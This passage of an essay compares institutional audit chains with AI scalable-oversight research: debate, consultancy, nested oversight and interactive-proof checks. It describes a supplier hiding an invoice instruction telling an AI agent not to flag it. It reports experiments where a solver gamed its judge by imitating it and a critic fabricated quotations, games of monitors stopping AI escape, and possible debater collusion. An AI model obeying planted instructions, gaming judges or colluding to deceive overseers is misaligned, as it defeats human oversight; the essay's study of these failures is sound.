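| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the auditor | No trained component | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

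If a developer will not disclose which components it uses, the second grade cannot exceed 1. A named person, not an AI system, must sign the opinion.

In their worked example, a company's AI agent compares invoices with orders and delivery receipts and flags mismatches. A supplier hides an instruction in a note on an invoice, telling the agent not to flag it. The company's internal audit team checks the work with a second agent, which uses the same model and reads the provider's ordinary logs. The team scores 1 for control and 1 for evidence, but 0 for shared components, because an instruction that deceived the first agent will probably deceive the second. The audit therefore gets 0, the same grade as a report by the first agent on itself.

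The company could instead hire an outside firm that uses another developer's model, plus a simple program that compares the three documents by fixed rules. With records from a sealed computer, the grades would be 2, 3 and 3, so the audit would get a 2. It could get a 3 only if someone other than the company appointed and paid the firm.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that the internal audit would surface 5.9% of the faults that its logs could reveal. Nobody measured this. Of every 100 such faults that the first agent misses, they assume that 90 have a cause that also defeats the second agent. The second agent would catch nearly all of the other ten, or 9.9 on average in their model. They then assume that an internal team reports 60% of what its agent finds:

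9.9% × 0.6 ≈ 5.9%

Other plausible assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also omits faults that the human team finds by its own testing, so 5.9% is not a reliable estimate of the success rate of internal audits.

In the model, an internal team with a different AI model and sealed records scores 51.6% for the kind of fault it is worst at finding, while an outside firm that uses the auditee's AI model scores 8.9% for its own worst kind. This is a useful warning against judging independence by the auditor's employer alone, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that 90% of the misses have a shared cause. If that share were only 46%, the figure Ghanem and Al-Bander infer for models from different developers, the outside firm would score about 46%. They propose planting faults in test agents to measure the real share.

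### Remedies for shared blind spots

Using a model from another developer is the easiest remedy. It costs little in computing, as the $15 audit showed, though a developer may refuse to send confidential transcripts to a rival's servers. The benefit depends on how the auditor combines the models' results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Following up every finding, as Tu and colleagues did, can therefore be better than taking a vote, and the same is true with human checkers. But it requires people with the time and knowledge to reject false alarms, and it cannot find a fault that every model misses.

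A weaker but better understood model may be less likely to cooperate with the model it is checking, and its mistakes may be less similar, but it will also miss more. In the earlier example, two checkers that each missed 30% of faults, with a correlation of 0.5, both missed 19.5%. Replacing the second with a weaker model that misses 50%, with a correlation of 0.1, lowers this to about 17%. If the weaker model misses 60%, the figure is about 20%, slightly worse than the original pair. Ghanem and Al-Bander give trusted weaker models a grade of at least 2 for shared components. That seems generous for an older model from the same developer, which should get no more than 1 according to their own table.

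Deterministic checks are programs that follow fixed rules. They share no training with any model, and anyone can rerun them and get the same result. They can show that a run is missing from a numbered log or that two invoices are identical. But someone has to specify each check in advance. When evaluators in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) searched transcripts for words that signal a refusal, they missed clear refusals that used other words. In the health official's case, a program could count the transcripts but not decide whether an answer would help someone grow a pathogen. It could also make the same mistake as the AI auditor if both read the same truncated file.

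People can find biases that all the AI judges share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of models' behaviour tended to match the models' descriptions of themselves, whereas human ratings of the same samples did not. More AI judges would not have revealed this bias. People also make mistakes, as when the experts overlooked the two dropped samples.

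Human reading is by far the most expensive remedy, so auditors have to sample. The sample should include transcripts that the AI cleared, because checking only those it flagged reveals false alarms but not misses. Suppose an AI auditor clears 6,000 transcripts and a specialist reads 200 of them at random. At five hours each, that takes more than six months of full-time work. If the specialist finds nothing, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of the cleared transcripts contain a fault the specialist would recognise. That could still be nearly 90 transcripts. If only one of the 6,000 contains a dangerous answer, the sample has a 1 in 30 chance of including it. Sampling can therefore show whether an AI auditor often misses things, but it is unlikely to find a single rare hazard.

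## How do these chains compare with scalable oversight?

A specialist who reads 200 of 6,000 transcripts relies on an AI auditor for the rest, and some of the 200 may contain reasoning the specialist can't follow. Scalable oversight is research on how a weaker judge, either a person or a trusted model, can reliably supervise a more capable AI system. The judge is in much the same position as the health official. The main difference is that the system under supervision, or a copy of it, usually supplies the arguments too, so it is both the auditee and the technical intermediary.

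### Four proposals and their institutional counterparts

In consultancy, one AI system, the consultant, argues for an answer, and a judge questions it before deciding. The judge relies on this questioning to expose a false answer. An overseer who has only a developer's safety report and a chance to question its staff is in a similar position. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline that better methods should beat. They often make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 50%. In "open consultancy", the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

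Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks a winner. Each system has a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Courts make a similar assumption when each side calls its own expert.

Decomposition splits a hard question into parts that a weak judge can handle. Iterated amplification combines answers to easier questions into a training signal for harder ones. Recursive reward modelling trains models to predict human preferences, then uses them to help evaluate more capable models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes both as ways to break a hard evaluation into simpler problems that people can supervise and recombine. An accounting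 firm does much the same when it has an engineer assess an oil field and an actuary assess pensions. The weak point is recombining the partial judgments. In a 2020 experiment described in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

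In nested oversight, a trusted weak model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of an even stronger one. European product certification has a similar sequence, in which a member state approves a notified body, which then approves a product. In both, a mistake at an early step can undermine every later step.

The parallels with accounting firms and notified bodies are inferences, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) themselves draw the parallel with juries in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which opens with a trial lawyers' saying that cases are won or lost in jury selection.

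### Debate before human and AI judges

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help judges. In 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but the results were less consistent when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct beliefs that judges already hold. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The human judges, recruited online, chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. About half started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

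Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy in consultancy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. About half of the gain from debate only brought the judges up to 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, and they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions, and the percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups that small, the nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be chance. The experiment is good evidence that debate helped these judges, but weaker evidence that it helped more than consultancy would have.

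AI judges did not consistently benefit from debate. The table shows accuracy before and after debate for judges that the researchers had not told to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Larger than chance would readily explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
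| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of the AI judges had probably met the facts in training, so they had less to learn from a debate than the humans did. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the debaters are more capable than the judge but the judge can still assess their arguments. Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, ended up slightly worse than chance.

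The researchers also tried panels of judges. Human panels did best when members voted separately and the votes of confident members counted more, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate added nothing. AI panels that had to reach a consensus became less accurate, falling from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In seven-judge panels drawn from five different models, being right was an advantage. An assurer who consults several evaluators could easily apply these findings by recording each one's opinion before they meet, though nobody has tested this on auditors.

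### When the judge already knows the AI's answer

Judges in most debate experiments don't know which side the AI system really favours, but an official usually knows what the specialists concluded and may assume they are right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation by giving each of 192 people four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an OpenAI model from 2023, which they knew was usually but not always right. It was right on three of every four questions.

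Questioning the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but accepting all of its answers would have given them 75%. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments had no clear effect on overall accuracy, although these participants did better on the questions the model got wrong.

In a second study, participants who checked a model's long answers by searching online became more confident in the answers, even when these were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They found that part of the advantage probably came from people knowing things the model did not. That part of the advantage shrinks as models learn more.

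These results suggest a demanding test for any assurer: its review should make the final opinion more accurate than adopting the specialists' conclusions unchanged would. Interviews with financial auditors suggest that some would fail, because they bent specialists' work to fit their own views. Besides overall accuracy, it matters which errors the assurer catches. A firm that always deferred would catch none of its specialists' mistakes, and missing one dangerous model may do far more harm than delaying several safe ones. The participants who read both sides caught more of the model's errors without a clear loss in overall accuracy, which may be a good trade.

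### Paying a critic to find faults

Debate can also be used to train a model, with the judge's verdicts determining which answers the model learns to repeat. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested how accurate such verdicts are, but did not train a model on them. A strong model answered 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. Unlike many earlier debaters, neither the strong model nor the critic had to defend an assigned position.

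Debate improved the judge's score over open consultancy in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings.

The pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of accepting them on trust. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% when a critic was present. It apparently relied on the critic to do the checking, although the critic was no better at it than the judge. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. PCAOB inspectors found a similar failure in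 auditors who filed specialists' reports without examining them.

A single critique produced almost all the benefit, and later rebuttals changed hardly any verdicts. On the programming problems, a second consultant arguing for the same answer helped less than a critic did. An overseer who can pay for one more document may therefore learn more from a critic's review than from a longer defence by the developer.

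Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further and trained a model on the verdicts. One copy of a Google model solved mathematics problems, another copy criticised the solutions, and a weaker model judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver learned to win votes with wrong answers. For example, it inserted comments that imitated the judge, and it did this in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the no-critic peak and this result. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points,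 because without an answer key nobody would know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also limited how well it could explain a subtle error. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because it got more reward for attacking those solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solver's work. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads players to deceive the judge unless something restrains them.

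An auditor whose fee rose with every fault it reported would have a similar incentive. The Gujarat reforms avoided this by paying for accuracy. Kenton and colleagues tried something comparable by rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, but the critic learned slowly, possibly because the judge's votes were noisy and hard to change.

### How far can a sequence of overseers reach?

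Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often nested oversight would work. They had language models play four games, each as both the overseer and the opponent:

- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them.
- In Debate, a judge tries to pick the debater who is defending the right answer.
- In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a harmful function hidden in a program.
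- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping its developer's control.

The researchers rated each model's skill in each role on the Elo scale, which chess players use. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so an overseer who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. To measure general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

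Nested oversight divides a large gap in ability into smaller ones. But every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply as they do in an audit. Suppose the most capable system is 400 points above the trusted overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. If equally able models are evenly matched, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps of 200 points succeed 24% × 24% ≈ 6% of the time, so adding an intermediate overseer lowers the chance of success. If the game instead gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two succeed 76% × 76% ≈ 58% of the time. A third step would lower the figure to 56%.

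For the actual games, Engels and colleagues estimated success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, at a general gap of 400 points and with the best number of steps for each game. The rates fall further as the gap grows. Debate's rate is higher largely because a judge who guesses is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

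The trends behind these figures are more encouraging for debate. On one set of questions, judges improved as general ability increased, but debaters got no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped attackers more than reviewers because stronger models wrote more working backdoors, not because they hid them better.

The games are far simpler than real oversight, and the researchers had to prompt the models to deceive. They also treated the steps as independent, but errors at one step could make errors at the next more or less likely. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about current systems. The multiplication is still a useful warning for anyone who hopes to solve a problem of expertise by adding a layer to an audit, because an extra layer helps only if checking is easier than deceiving at that layer.

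### Random checks on a conference schedule

Zhang and colleagues ask when a person can safely accept an argument that they could not have produced. They use interactive proofs, a model from theoretical computer science in which a weak verifier questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The model's guarantee against accepting a false claim holds no matter how the prover answers. Their main addition is to allow for a human verifier who makes mistakes.

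In their example, a language model proposes a conference schedule with ten sessions and claims that it has no conflicts.

1. The organiser fixes the schedule and the records of who is available, so the model can't change them during the review.
2. The organiser lists everything that has to be true. There is one availability requirement for each session, and for each of the 45 pairs of sessions there is one requirement about rooms and one about speakers, which makes 100 in all.
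3. The organiser draws a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records.
4. One failed check is enough to reject the schedule. The organiser accepts it only after enough passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen limit, here 5%.

Suppose the only conflict is that a speaker called Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organiser draws the requirement about Lee's two sessions, no answer from the model can hide the overlap. But each draw has only a 1 in 100 chance of landing on it. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, a schedule with one conflict could pass a single check with a probability as high as

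1 − 0.9 × 1/100 = 0.991

It takes 332 checks to bring the chance of passing every one below 5%, since 0.991³³² ≈ 0.05. An organiser with time for only 20 would be guaranteed just a 17% chance of catching the conflict.

Adding checks to catch false claims would also make a good schedule more likely to be rejected, because each check is another chance for the organiser to make a mistake. If the model always supplies the right records but every mistake by the organiser makes a check fail, a schedule with no conflicts passes all 20 checks only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰) and almost never passes all 332.

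Checking each of the 100 requirements once would be better here than making 332 random draws, which would check some requirements more than once. Random checking works much better when a single fault shows up in many of the possible checks. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a lengthy multiplication of two grids of numbers. A shortcut from 1977 tests the result using a random string of zeros and ones, and catches any error at least half the time. On their assumptions about human error, five such tests accept a wrong result at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. With four tests, the upper bound on accepting a wrong result rises above 5%. With six, the lower bound on accepting a correct one falls below 90%. Redoing the whole multiplication is exact in principle, but on the same assumptions the person doing it makes a mistake about 6% of the time.

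This method works well for a narrow claim about completeness, but not for a claim like "no serious help with a pathogen", because nobody can list everything that would have to be true for that claim to hold. Suppose a developer says it has sent the evaluators every test run, but has withheld 700 of 1,000. If an outsider has a reliable list of the run numbers and asks for three at random, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) that at least one will be missing. If the developer has withheld a single damning run, three requests will almost certainly miss it. This application to audits is an inference from the model.

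Spending a whole audit following leads is also risky in this model, because an AI system can steer a reviewer's questions through its answers, much as a company's staff can steer an auditor. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the organiser ask follow-up questions but reserve some rounds for random draws, the only rounds with a guaranteed chance of finding a fault. If one round in five is random, the schedule needs 1,663 passed checks instead of 332.

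Nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out such reviews reliably. The researchers did simulate one language model questioning another freely, without the random checks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers to difficult science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted them in 6% of runs, or 9% when Sonnet was told that it faced a smaller model. Haiku did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test on which Sonnet was trying to answer correctly. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25% of the right ones. Questioning seems to add little when the questioner doesn't understand the subject well enough to ask the right questions.

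### Where the comparison breaks down

The experiments above have no equivalent of liability, reputation or whistleblowers, so this paragraph's claims about how these would apply to debate are inferences. An evaluation company can lose a lawsuit or its next client, and its staff can lose their careers. An AI debater has no money, and its developer may replace it within months. The developer has a reputation and can be sued, but these pressures affect the debater only through how the developer trains it. A debate also has no equivalent of an employee who notices what happened outside the transcript and reports it.

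Training can be a stronger incentive than any of these, because it changes a model's behaviour after thousands of debates, while lawsuits over one certifier's work on breast implants ended differently in France and Germany. Debates are also easy to repeat. Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from AI systems. Researchers can set up a debate so that one side gains only what the other loses. Two audit firms hoping to work for the same few developers will rarely oppose each other so completely.

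Debaters are scored as rivals, but they may be less opposed than that implies. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, both debaters were copies of the same model. If neither copy can see a fault, neither will raise it. Using models from two developers would only partly solve this, because different companies' models are highly correlated. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might also work together to deceive the judge. Neither could gain from that within the game, but two copies with a shared goal outside it might pursue that goal regardless of who wins. Human checkers can collude too, as the Gujarat researchers warned about their engineering colleges, but they have separate careers and can expose each other.

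Debate also can't supply evidence that the developer has withheld, whereas institutions can respond with subpoenas, surprise visits and protection for whistleblowers.

An AI protocol can build in the step that institutions most often leave out, which is acting on the findings. In debate training, the judge's verdict automatically changes the model, whereas most adverse findings about frontier models have led to no public response. This is an advantage only if the verdict is right, since the solver learned to impersonate its judge through automatic training on bad verdicts.

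### What each side could borrow

Some of these exchanges come from the researchers themselves, while others are inferences.

| Idea | Comes from | Could help | Who draws the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels of varied judges who vote separately | Juries and research on crowds | AI debate | Carro and colleagues |
| Numerical limits on the failure rate | Aviation and nuclear power | Nested oversight | Engels and colleagues |
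| Testing beforehand whether the critic beats the judge | AI debate | Assurers hiring a second evaluator | Elasky and colleagues for AI; inference for assurers |
| Reserving some checks for random draws | Interactive proofs | Auditors | Zhang and colleagues for people reviewing AI answers; inference for auditors |
| A rival evaluator's written critique | AI debate | Regulators and boards | Inference |
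| Planting faults to test the whole chain | AI debate experiments | Regulators and boards | Inference |
| Paying for accuracy, not for faults found | Gujarat | Training AI critics | Inference |

A rival evaluator would be most useful where the overseer cannot see the evidence but both evaluators can. In the early experiments, debate did best under similar conditions, when only the debaters could read the text. A board committee could commission a second evaluator, with the same access as the embedded evaluator, to write a short critique of the embedded evaluator's full report. The critique should point to particular records so that the committee or its staff can check at least some of them. Otherwise the committee may treat it as more testimony, as the judges did in the unsuccessful pairings. The second evaluator's fee should not depend on whether it finds fault.

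Planted faults could test the whole oversight chain, not only the evaluator. Experiments on debate measure whether the judge reaches the right answer, which depends on everyone who handled the evidence. Laboratory proficiency tests usually assess only the laboratory. A regulator could plant a fault in a test model, let the specialists, the signing firm and the author of the summary do their usual work, and then ask the official whether the model is safe. With 50 such tests, the regulator could estimate a success rate near 50% to within about 14 percentage points. The regulator would have to correct each false report before anyone acted on it.

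Institutions could also adjust their caution as Overman and Bayati adjust an AI agent's. Their method penalises actions that a group of weaker overseers scores very differently from a safe default, such as doing nothing. After each action, it updates the weight of that penalty:

new weight = old weight + step size × (violation − target rate)

Here "violation" is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if it did not. With a target of 5% and a step size of 1, a violation raises the weight by 0.95 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.05, so the weight holds steady when one action in 20 is a violation. In their tests, weaker overseers kept a deliberately misaligned coding agent close to the target violation rate.

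A regulator could likewise demand deeper audits after each failure and gradually relax them after good results. But the rule requires knowing whether each action did harm, and a regulator that treated a lack of reported harm as success would keep relaxing its audits while failures went unnoticed.
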